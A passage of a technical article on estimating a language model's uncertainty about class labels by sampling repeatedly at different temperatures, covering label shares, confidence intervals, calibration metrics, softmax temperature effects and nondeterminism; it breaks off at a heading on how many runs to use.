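# Estimating a language model's uncertainty about class labels by repeated sampling at varied temperatures

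## Repeated runs, label shares and what a confidence interval means

Large language models can classify text. A company can use one to sort incoming messages by type, and a political scientist can use one to mark which tweets carry a certain narrative. Unlike a conventional statistical model, a language model returns a label for each text without a standard error or confidence interval. A common remedy is to run the same text through the model several times and see how much the labels vary. For example, a model might label a message to a phone company "complaint" in seven of ten runs and "question" in the other three. "Complaint" is the obvious choice, but it is harder to say how far to trust the 7 out of 10, because it is evidence about how this model behaves on this message, and the person using the result usually wants to know whether the message really is a complaint.

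### Why ten runs can give two labels

The message is one *item*, and each call to the model that returns one label for it is a *run*. In each run, the model writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Knowing Your Uncertainty* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a guide for social scientists, describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, giving probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, written T, flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw.

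With a fixed prompt, the model computes the same next-token probabilities on every run, apart from hardware effects, and chance enters only when a token is sampled. If the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.7 and "question" 0.3, ten runs behave like ten independent draws with those probabilities. The probability of a label several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning sequences that end in that label.

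At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should give the same output, but in practice runs often differ. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, tried six models and found no combination of temperature and random seed that made all of them deterministic. They point to parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order and to small differences in floating-point arithmetic. The one model they ran on their own machine, a small Llama 3, gave the same output on every run after they fixed the seed.

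An item's *label distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a model returns each label for that item, under a stated prompt, model version and temperature. Someone who sees only the model's answers can estimate each probability by the *label share*, the fraction of the item's valid runs that returned that label. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) took ten runs per text and dropped any output that they could not read as a label. If two runs fail this way and seven return "complaint", the share for "complaint" is 7/8, or 0.875, instead of 0.7, so a reader needs the number of failures to interpret the count of seven. Cook and Song also note that ten runs give confidence only in steps of 10%, which may affect the results. Between 5 and 20 runs is usual, according to Zhang and colleagues.

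### Majority share, margin and entropy

Most people reduce the label shares to one number. The *majority share* is the share of the most frequent label, 0.7 for the phone message. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes it as the most common metric of its kind. It is the sampled counterpart of the largest class probability in an ordinary classifier. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) subtracts that probability from one to get a simple uncertainty score. The *margin* is the gap between the top two shares, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. *Entropy*, measured in bits, is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all the label shares p. For the phone message it is 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881, and it is zero when every run gives the same label.

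| Labels in ten runs | Majority share | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.469 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.881 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.157 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 |

Majority share, margin and entropy can differ on whether an item has become more certain. If ten runs split 7, 2 and 1 instead of 7 and 3, the majority share stays the same, the margin indicates more certainty, and the entropy indicates less. *CaliDist* (2026) rescales entropy by dividing it by log₂ of the number of different answers that appeared, then subtracts the result from one to get a confidence score. The score is 0.12 for the 7 and 3 split but 0.27 for 7, 2 and 1, so a stray third label raises the confidence even though it also raises the entropy. Dividing by log₂ of the number of *permitted* labels avoids this problem. With four permitted labels,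 the scores are 0.56 and 0.42.

Entropy also measures something different from the other two. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) use "uncertainty" for how much the answers to an input vary and "confidence" for how well supported one particular answer is. By these definitions, entropy measures uncertainty and a label share measures confidence. In their question-answering experiments, confidence was a better guide than uncertainty to whether a given answer was right.

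### What a confidence interval covers

With only ten runs, the share of 0.7 could easily have been different. A model with exactly even odds between the two labels would answer "complaint" seven or more times out of ten in about 17% of cases. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this chance variation. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time if the whole set of runs were repeated many times. For 7 out of 10, one standard method (Wilson's) gives a range from about 0.40 to 0.89. This range includes 0.5, so ten runs are too few to show that "complaint" is the model's more likely answer.

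*Coverage* is how often the intervals from a rule contain the quantity they are meant to contain. To measure it, one could take 1,000 items, estimate the model's label probabilities for each from several thousand runs, then build an interval for each item from ten fresh runs. If a 95% rule works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the value estimated from the larger set of runs. The 95% describes how often the rule succeeds across many intervals, whereas the particular range from 0.40 to 0.89 either contains the model's probability or misses it.

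### Three quantities that reports confuse

So far the true value has been *the probability that the model gives this item this label*. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) define a related quantity, the chance that an independent run returns the same answer as the one already obtained. Each further run is then a Bernoulli draw, which either matches that answer or doesn't, with a fixed chance of matching, so the formulas for proportions apply. Zollo, Wang and Zemel add that this chance is "not a correctness probability".

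*The probability that the label is correct* also depends on the gold label, which is the reference label, usually from human annotators, used to score predictions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of a single response from the model's expected accuracy on the item, meaning the fraction of correct responses over infinitely many runs. Suppose the model's probability of answering "complaint" is 0.7. If the annotators also chose "complaint", its expected accuracy on the message is 0.7 and the majority label is right. If they chose "question", its expected accuracy is 0.3 and the majority label is wrong. The ten runs look the same in both cases. It is therefore more useful to treat "probability correct" as a rate over comparable items, which cannot be measured by rerunning one message: the share of messages with seven in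 ten runs agreeing whose majority label matches the gold label.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model answered 296 forecasting questions, ten times each at ten temperatures. As T rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of runs agreeing with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37%. The share of runs that agree is therefore not the probability that the answer is right. The free-text answers blur the comparison, though. With a fixed set of labels, average accuracy per run can never exceed the average share of the most common label, so the 30% must have been calculated with a stricter definition of "same answer" than the 37%.

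The word "coverage" is ambiguous in the same way. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) outlines a procedure for questions with numerical answers, which involves sampling repeatedly at several temperatures, taking the middle 95% of the answers as the interval, and keeping the temperature at which 95% of the intervals contain the true answer. The paper's experiments don't include this procedure because it requires so much sampling. Its coverage is measured against the true answer, whereas coverage for a label share is measured against the model's own probability of giving that label, and can be perfect even when the label is wrong.

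*The model's accuracy over a whole dataset* is a third quantity, and the one most evaluation papers report. Blackwell and colleagues gave their six models two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 questions and one of 5,760, and repeated each test up to 30 times. From the scores they computed a prediction interval, which is a range for the mean of a future batch of repeats:

mean ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

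Here n is the number of completed repeats, n′ the number in the future batch, s the standard deviation of the scores and t a critical value from Student's t-distribution. Three repeats scoring 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85 give s = 0.01 and t = 4.30, so the interval for the mean of the next three is 0.84 ± 0.035. A confidence interval for the underlying mean is narrower, at ± 0.025, because it leaves out the chance variation in the future batch.

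With T = 0 and a fixed seed, Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three repeats to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01. A steady total score is little evidence that the answers to single questions are steady. If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering each of 5,760 questions correctly, and the answers are independent, its total score varies by only about 0.006 between repeats. On 100 questions, the same model's score would vary by about 0.046. The interval also applies only to the set-up that was tested. The same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's over 90 repeats of the small test, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013).

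Those intervals hold the test items fixed. Fraile-Hernández and Peñas (2025), in *On Measuring Large Language Models Performance with Inferential Statistics*, let the items vary too. They ran a small Qwen model 30 times on Spanish tweets by diplomats. Their method pools the pairs of predicted and gold labels from several runs, draws a new test set from the pool with replacement, and computes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It repeats the draw 5,000 times to get a distribution of scores. They report that intervals from three runs contained 100% of the plausible outcomes, against at most 63% for older methods with eight runs. The comparison probably favors the new method, because resampling the items widens the interval and an interval for a mean is not meant to contain the scores of individual runs. An interval that is wider than necessary can also easily reach 100% coverage.

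### Scoring confidence against gold labels

With gold labels for a sample of items, one can check whether the majority share works as a probability of being correct. For example, a sample of 20 might have ten items with a majority share of 0.7, where five of the majority labels are right, and ten with a share of 1.0, where nine are right.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct labels. It is poor in this example, since labels given a confidence of 0.7 were correct at a rate of 0.5, and those given 1.0 at a rate of 0.9. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is a weighted average of such gaps. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) sets out the standard method, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and puts each item in the bin for its confidence. The gap for each bin is the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the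 bin's share of the items. The example gives ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on how the bins are chosen, so figures from different schemes are not strictly comparable. Zollo and colleagues use twelve bins with equal numbers of items, while others use ten of equal width.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.7 scores 0.09 when the label is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. The average over the 20 items is 0.195. Lower is better, but a score of zero may be unattainable. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score against single responses equals the score against expected accuracy plus the variance of correctness between runs. For an item that the model gets right in 70% of runs, that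 variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a confidence of exactly 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21.

*Discrimination* is how well the confidence ranks correct labels above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 14 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, which make 84 pairs. The correct label has the higher confidence in 45 pairs, the wrong label has it in 5, and the two tie in 34. AUROC is therefore (45 + 17)/84 = 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties are common when the shares come from only a handful of runs.

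A confidence score can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Fourteen of the 20 labels are right, so giving every item a confidence of 0.7 would produce an ECE of zero. The AUROC would be 0.5, so the score would not help in choosing which labels to check. Halving every confidence in the original example leaves AUROC at 0.74 and raises ECE to 0.275.

### Where the method came from

Majority voting over sampled answers began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on a problem, sampled 40 solutions and kept the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also reported that the percentage of solutions agreeing with the most frequent answer was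 highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Later researchers used this percentage itself as a confidence score for text classification and other tasks. Wang and colleagues used one temperature per model in their main experiments, but by 2026 some users were mixing temperatures. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a paper on extracting fields from documents, includes a baseline of five runs at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. Agreement among these runs reached an AUROC of 0.744 and an ECE of 0.075.

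## How temperature changes the labels a model returns

People sample at several temperatures because they hope to see more of a model's uncertainty than a single temperature would show. Whether this works depends on how temperature affects each sample. For the simplest kind of label, we can answer this with a short calculation.

Temperature enters the softmax function as a divisor. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, give the formula, in which z_i is the raw score of token i and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary:

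p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and one above 1 narrows them. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so the software treats it as a special case.

Suppose that a task has three permitted labels, each a single token, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary for now. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the first label has a probability of 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. The same steps at other temperatures give:

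| T | First label | Second label | Third label | Chance that ten runs all return the first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.3% |

The scores are the same in every row, so a label share means little unless you know the temperature. If a model labels the phone message "complaint" with probability 0.7 at T = 1, that probability rises to 0.986 at T = 0.2, and ten runs would all agree 87% of the time.

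### Labels of one token

Temperature divides every score by the same positive number, which leaves the scores in the same order. It therefore never changes which one-token label is most probable, and with enough runs the majority label is the same at every setting. With few runs, a high temperature makes the majority less reliable. In eleven runs on the phone message, "complaint" would be the majority label 92% of the time at T = 1 but only 76% at T = 2.

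For a one-token label, sampling at several temperatures also adds no information beyond the scores. The odds of the first label against the second are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T), so the gap between the scores determines the odds at every temperature. Raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probabilities at temperature T. For the phone message at T = 0.5, squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.845 and 0.155. Sampling at five temperatures therefore estimates one set of score gaps indirectly. If the provider discloses token probabilities, a single call gives them without sampling error.

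### Longer labels and labels that follow reasoning

When labels are several tokens long, the most probable label can change with temperature. Suppose the permitted labels are "outage", "billing question" and "billing complaint". At T = 1 the model starts with "outage" with probability 0.4 and with "billing" with probability 0.6, and after "billing" it continues with "question" 55% of the time and "complaint" 45% of the time. The three labels then have probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so "outage" is the most probable. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28, so "billing question" is the most probable. At T = 0 the model always answers "billing question", because the software picks the most probable token at each step and never compares whole labels. Someone with the token probabilities could still calculate the label probabilities at any temperature without sampling. The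 problem disappears if every label starts with a different token and the rest of the label is then nearly certain.

When the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, so changing the temperature changes the probabilities of the reasoning paths that lead to each label. For example, the reasoning might open in one of four ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to "question", and the other three have a probability of 0.2 each and lead to "complaint". At T = 1, "complaint" is the more likely label, with a probability of 0.6. At T = 0.5, the probability of the most likely opening rises to 0.57, which makes "question" the more likely label.

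The scores for the label tokens are also much less informative when the model reasons first, because they depend on the particular reasoning it has just written, and summing over every possible line of reasoning is infeasible. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested how much this matters in a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model. When the model had to answer immediately, its token scores reproduced the distribution of sampled answers almost exactly (a correlation of 0.982). But the immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on only 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two further sets. Repeated runs of a reasoning model can therefore provide information that its token scores before reasoning do not.

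Models increasingly reason before they return a label. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't switch off that model's reasoning, so its labels always follow a reasoning path. Some models no longer let users control the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, so a temperature sweep on that model would repeat the same condition under different names.

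### Accuracy usually stays level while agreement falls

The clearest example is the forecasting study's temperature experiment. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of about 37% up to T = 1.6, while agreement fell by more than half. The paper reports the low of 30% agreement at about T = 1.6 in its main text, but at T = 2.0, the highest setting, in its detailed results. The average number of different answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50 over the full temperature range. At T = 2.0, accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and only 92% of outputs contained an answer the researchers could extract. If the missing answers count as wrong, they account for most of the drop, since 92% of 37% is 34%.

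Several 2026 papers also report that accuracy changed little over narrower temperature ranges. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested four open-weight models on 1,094 questions and found that the rate of complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 1. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Without a reference solution, its average error stayed between 18.5% and 19.7% of the available marks. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* tested whether models can tell if a document contradicts itself, a task closer to labeling. Two models that combined several sampled answers did about equally well at T = 0.5 and T = 1.0.

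It is a little surprising for accuracy on one-token labels to stay level as temperature rises. Suppose there are only two labels, and a model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 on every item at T = 1, which becomes 0.75 at T = 2. If the preferred label is right on 80% of items, the average accuracy of a single run falls from 0.74 to 0.65. If it is right on half of them, accuracy stays at 0.50, because the model returns the right label less often on one half of the items and more often on the other. Accuracy can also stay level if most probabilities are extreme. A label with a probability of 0.999 at T = 1 still has 0.990 at T = 1.5. Accuracy can stay level for a model that reasons before answering, too, because it can often reach the same answer by a different path.

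Raising the temperature helps estimate uncertainty only if the added variation falls mainly on the items the model is unsure about. Bono and colleagues tested this on entity linking, in which a model matches a table cell to an entry in a knowledge base by choosing from a list of candidates. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on 200 cells. At each setting, they ranked the cells by the entropy of the answers and measured how quickly overall accuracy would rise if a person corrected the most uncertain cells first. Intermediate temperatures worked best. At low temperatures the answers varied too little to show which cells were uncertain, and at high temperatures much of the variation was noise. Bono and colleagues chose T = 1.0 for their other experiments. Their measure depends on the accuracy of the answers as well as the quality of the ranking, and they rescaled it for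 each model, so it shows which temperature works best but not how much worse the others are.

### Whether temperature changes the majority answer

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, found that temperature affected the accuracy and variability of single responses but rarely changed the answer that won the vote. They give no figures for this, but they offer an explanation that separates the most popular wrong answer from all other wrong answers. A question's "bewilderment", η, is the probability that the model gives one of these other wrong answers. Its "deceptiveness", δ, is the probability that the model gives the most popular wrong answer when it doesn't give one of the others. The right answer then has a probability of (1 − η)(1 − δ), and the most popular wrong answer has a probability of (1 − η)δ.

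On this account, raising the temperature increases η, the share of stray answers, but doesn't change δ, the share of the remaining answers that go to the popular wrong answer. With δ = 0.3, raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the right answer's share from 0.63 to 0.42 and the popular wrong answer's share from 0.27 to 0.18, so the right answer remains more common.

Under the softmax formula, this can't be exactly right for one-token labels. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the first label is correct. The second label's share of the top two labels' combined probability is 12% at T = 0.5, 27% at T = 1 and 34% at T = 1.5, so δ rises with temperature. But δ approaches one half without crossing it, so the conclusion about the majority still holds. For longer labels and labels given after reasoning, δ isn't guaranteed to stay below one half, and "rarely" is an empirical finding about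 the arithmetic problems and clinical notes that Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues used with Llama 3 models.

Variation between runs is more useful when their scores are averaged than when each run only casts one vote, because a mean of several scores can separate two candidates that tie on a single call. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a model scored four candidate responses to find the best one. With a single call, it was right 71–73% of the time at every temperature from 0 to 1. Averaging eight calls improved accuracy, and the gain grew with temperature, from 4.6 percentage points at T = 0 to 9.8. A smaller test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) also supports averaging. A model scored 30 responses five times each, and the typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 1.01 at T = 1,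 but the correlation between the mean scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88.

### A study in which accuracy rose steeply

Shahi and Hummel (2025) report quite different results in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automating Categorization*. They had four open-weight models assign scientific papers to five broad fields, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. When the prompt listed the fields, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0.34 at T = 0.2 to 0.82 at T = 0.8, then fell to 0.72 at T = 1.0. Mistral Nemo's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.76, then fell to 0.62. They concluded that a higher temperature seems to help.

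Flattening the probabilities could hardly raise average accuracy from 0.14 at T = 0.2 to 0.76 at a higher temperature. If each label were a single token, the average could never exceed 0.57. Raising the temperature makes the right label less likely if it is the most probable one, and otherwise its probability can't pass 0.5. The best case is therefore 14% of items at a probability of 1 and the rest at 0.5. The actual labels, such as "Physical Sciences & Mathematics", have several tokens, so the limit doesn't strictly apply, but such a large rise would still be remarkable.

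Several of the scores at T = 0.2 are below the 20% expected from random guessing among five fields. A model that does worse than guessing is probably losing points for something other than its choice of field, such as wording. One of the two prompts didn't list the permitted fields, and in the paper's example of that prompt, the model returned "Social Science" where the expected label was "Social and Behavioral Sciences". At a low temperature, a model would repeat the same unmatched wording on every paper it classified, and at a higher one it might produce the expected wording more often. But accuracy rose just as steeply with the prompt that listed the fields, so wording is at most part of the explanation.

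The number of texts behind each score is also uncertain. Shahi and Hummel report classifying 59,344 texts, yet all 40 accuracies are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each score came from 50 texts. With 50 texts, the margin of error on a score of 0.5 is about ±0.14. That could explain the dip between T = 0.8 and T = 1.0, but not a rise from 0.14 to 0.76. Gemma and Phi also have identical scores under both prompts at T = 0.2 and T = 0.4, even though one prompt contained far more information. The most likely explanation is that something else in the set-up or scoring varied along with the temperature. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence against the many sweeps in which accuracy hardly changed.

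### Why labels still flip at temperature zero

Blackwell and colleagues' finding that runs can differ even at T = 0 also holds for pass-or-fail labels. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which a model grades answers as pass or fail. The tool's code didn't set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and for some borderline items up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Setting T = 0 reduced the problem, but in a test of 690 calls, one or two of seven borderline items still changed labels between runs, even when Tamba restricted each draw to the single most probable token. The rate would presumably be much lower among ordinary items.

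The same prompt can return different labels because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of addition according to the batch's size and shape. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores in different batches, which may change the highest-scoring token when two are nearly tied.

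Blackwell and colleagues attributed the variation partly to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls that explanation incomplete, following an analysis by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. They found that the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the main cause is changing server load, which affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls the sampling. Another possible cause, according to the physics-marking study, is that some models route tokens between specialized sub-networks called "experts".

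These numerical differences can change a token only when the top two probabilities are close. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the difference must be larger than the gap between them, and that swapping "the" for "that" in the reasoning may leave the final answer unchanged. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the differences, measured on several types of chip, were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

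When a one-token label changes between runs at T = 0, this suggests that the top labels have nearly equal probabilities. Ten identical labels at T = 0 show very little about the model's uncertainty, since a label with a probability of 0.7 would give the same result as one with 0.999. If the model reasons before it answers, the label has many more chances to change, because one different token early in the reasoning can change the rest of it.

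In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) used *dhAIBench*, a tool for testing models on linguistic annotation, to have three models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation. They measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two runs match completely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored exactly 1 at T = 0 and T = 0.5. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with reasoning switched on, stayed at about 0.77–0.80 from T = 0 to T = 1, so lowering the temperature to 0 made its labels almost no more repeatable.

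### Malformed output at high temperatures

At high temperatures, the model becomes more likely to draw tokens that aren't labels. Suppose the vocabulary contains the same three labels, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and 100,000 other tokens with a score of −15 each. The chance of drawing one of the other tokens is 0.3% at T = 1, 40% at T = 1.5 and 91% at T = 2. Real scores vary more, and many systems exclude unlikely tokens before each draw, but the calculation shows why output can go from usable to useless within a narrow range of temperatures.

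Longer answers are more likely to fail. If each token has a 0.5% chance of spoiling the output, a one-token label fails once in 200 runs, whereas a 50-token answer fails 22% of the time. Tichý and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a structured format in which a misplaced bracket or quotation mark can make the whole answer unreadable. The failure rate at high temperatures varied widely between models. At T = 1.5, both of the DeepSeek model's runs through the 115 items failed entirely. At the same temperature, 28 of GLM-5.1's 345 responses failed, and its kappa fell to 0.74 from around 0.9 at T = 1 and below. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had only one failed response even at T = 2, where its kappa was still 0.88.

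Higher temperatures sometimes change the format of a model's response but not the answer it contains. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions on a numerical scale. Raising the temperature mostly made them depart from the required template and add extra text. The ratings stayed largely stable, except for those of a Qwen model, which spread out considerably. A strict parser would discard many answers that a more lenient one would recover.

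Discarding failed runs makes the label shares less precise because fewer valid runs remain. It can also bias the shares if the reasoning that leads to one label fails more often than the reasoning that leads to another. For example, if "complaint" and "question" are equally likely, but the reasoning that leads to "complaint" is longer and fails 40% of the time, against 10% for "question", then "complaint" would average about 0.4 of the valid runs instead of 0.5. Extra runs at the same temperature would not correct this bias.

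## Choosing the temperatures, the number of runs and the model

Anyone planning repeated runs has to decide whether to use one temperature or several, how wide a range to cover, how many runs to do, how to treat unusable answers and what to record. The choice of model can settle the first two questions, because many of the newest closed models don't accept a temperature setting.

### The case for several temperatures

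The best temperature for spotting wrong answers differs between models and tasks. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that an entropy score separated the right answers of Falcon-40B, an open-weight model, from its wrong ones best at T = 0.6 on trivia questions but at T = 0.3 on arithmetic problems. For a smaller Falcon model, the best setting on the same trivia questions was 1.0. Finding the best setting takes gold labels and many runs, and the search starts again with every new model or task. Their method avoids the search by spreading the runs over a range:

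1. Choose a lowest and a highest temperature, and a probability distribution over the range between them.
2. Draw one temperature from that distribution for each planned run.
3. Run the model on the same question once at each of those temperatures.
4. Compute the uncertainty score from all the answers together, as if they came from a single setting.

In their tests, they ran each question five times, drawing the temperatures without replacement from five equally spaced values between 0.1 and 1.0 (0.100, 0.325, 0.550, 0.775 and 1.000). Every question therefore got each temperature exactly once, and only the order was random.

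Cecere and colleagues tested mixed temperatures on four models with 7 to 40 billion parameters and four sets of open-ended questions, covering general knowledge, arithmetic and biology. For each question they also took a separate answer at T = 0.1, which another model marked as right or wrong, and they used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty score predicted the mark. They compared the results with those from the fixed temperature that performed best on the test questions themselves. On average, the AUROC was 3.77% lower with mixed temperatures, 5.34% lower with a single temperature chosen for its average performance on other models and datasets, and 5.85% lower with one picked at random. If the best fixed temperature gives an AUROC of 0.80, the other three give about 0.770, 0.757 and 0.753.

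Mixing temperatures has a small advantage over using a single one, and much of it may come from one model. Of the study's five uncertainty scores, "discrete semantic entropy" is the closest to the entropy of label shares, but it uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning. Its AUROC averaged 0.738 with mixed temperatures and 0.722 with the best average temperature. Nearly all of that gap comes from Falcon-40B (0.750 against 0.693), the only one of the four models without instruction tuning. The averages for the other three were 0.734 and 0.732. This is likely because the "best average" temperature for Falcon-40B came from the three instruction-tuned models and suited it badly. Mixing temperatures seems to help mainly by reducing the risk of choosing a bad one.

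Cecere and colleagues also report that their method reached statistical parity with the best fixed temperature in every combination they tested. The largest gaps are hard to reconcile with that claim. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, one score had an AUROC of 0.754 with mixed temperatures and 0.824 at the best fixed temperature. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each figure should be only about ±0.03. However, choosing the best fixed temperature on the test questions inflates the AUROC that the method is compared with.

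### Why fixed labels may be different

An open question has many possible wrong answers, and sampling them requires some randomness. When there are only two possible labels, each one token long, every temperature above zero would give the same ranking of items by certainty if there were enough runs. The choice of temperature therefore matters only because there are few runs.

When there are only a few runs, sampling at low temperatures wastes some of them. For example, the model labels the phone message "complaint" with probability 0.7 at T = 1. At the five temperatures of the grid, from lowest to highest, that probability is 1.00, 0.93, 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70. With one run at each temperature, all five return "complaint" 40% of the time, compared with 17% for five runs at T = 1. The run at T = 0.1 is nearly certain to return the most likely label for this message or any other item with a clear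 favorite.

With mixed temperatures, the label share also estimates something different: the label's probability in the item's *pooled distribution*, which is the average of the item's label distributions over the temperatures used. For the phone message on this grid, the pooled probability of "complaint" is 0.84, which isn't the model's probability at any of the five temperatures. The pooled probability depends on the grid, so two people with different grids will get different shares from the same model without either being wrong.

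These objections are weaker when the model reasons before it labels, because different temperatures then favor different lines of reasoning. The results of Cecere and colleagues might apply to that case, but their models were small and old by current standards and answered in sentences rather than labels.

Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, sample at six temperatures, from 0.25 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, and score each answer by its similarity to the others. They point out that one can use the high-temperature answers just to score the low-temperature ones. For class labels, this would mean taking the label from a run at T = 0.25 and using the higher-temperature runs only to estimate confidence in it. A stray label at T = 1.5 could then lower the confidence but not become the answer. Their tasks were question answering, summarization and writing database queries, so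 this approach too is untested on fixed labels.

For a fixed set of labels, a single moderate temperature is usually the better default. T = 1 uses the model's probabilities as they are, and Bono and colleagues settled on it after their sweep. With a single temperature, the label share estimates one label distribution, so the interval is simple to compute. Several temperatures make more sense for an unfamiliar model with no gold labels to test it on, or for checking whether the majority label changes with temperature. Each temperature should then get the same number of runs, and at least two. With only one run at each, it would be impossible to tell whether a label changed because of the temperature or by chance.

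### Setting the range

The lowest temperature should be high enough for the labels to vary. The highest depends on when the output starts to break down, which differs between models, so a pilot at the highest temperature under consideration is worthwhile. If 300 calls on a mixture of items produce no invalid answers, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. If failures are common, the simplest remedy is to lower the maximum temperature.

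Two other settings can cancel the effect of temperature. *Top-k* restricts each draw to the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Bhattacharjya and colleagues used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.7, which helps to keep long answers coherent at T = 1.5. A top-p of 0.7 is unsuitable for one-token labels, because any label with a probability above 0.7 becomes the only one the software can return. An item whose top label has a probability of 0.75 then looks as certain as one at 0.999. For labels, top-p should be 1, and top-k should be off or at least no smaller than the number of labels.

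### How many runs to buy

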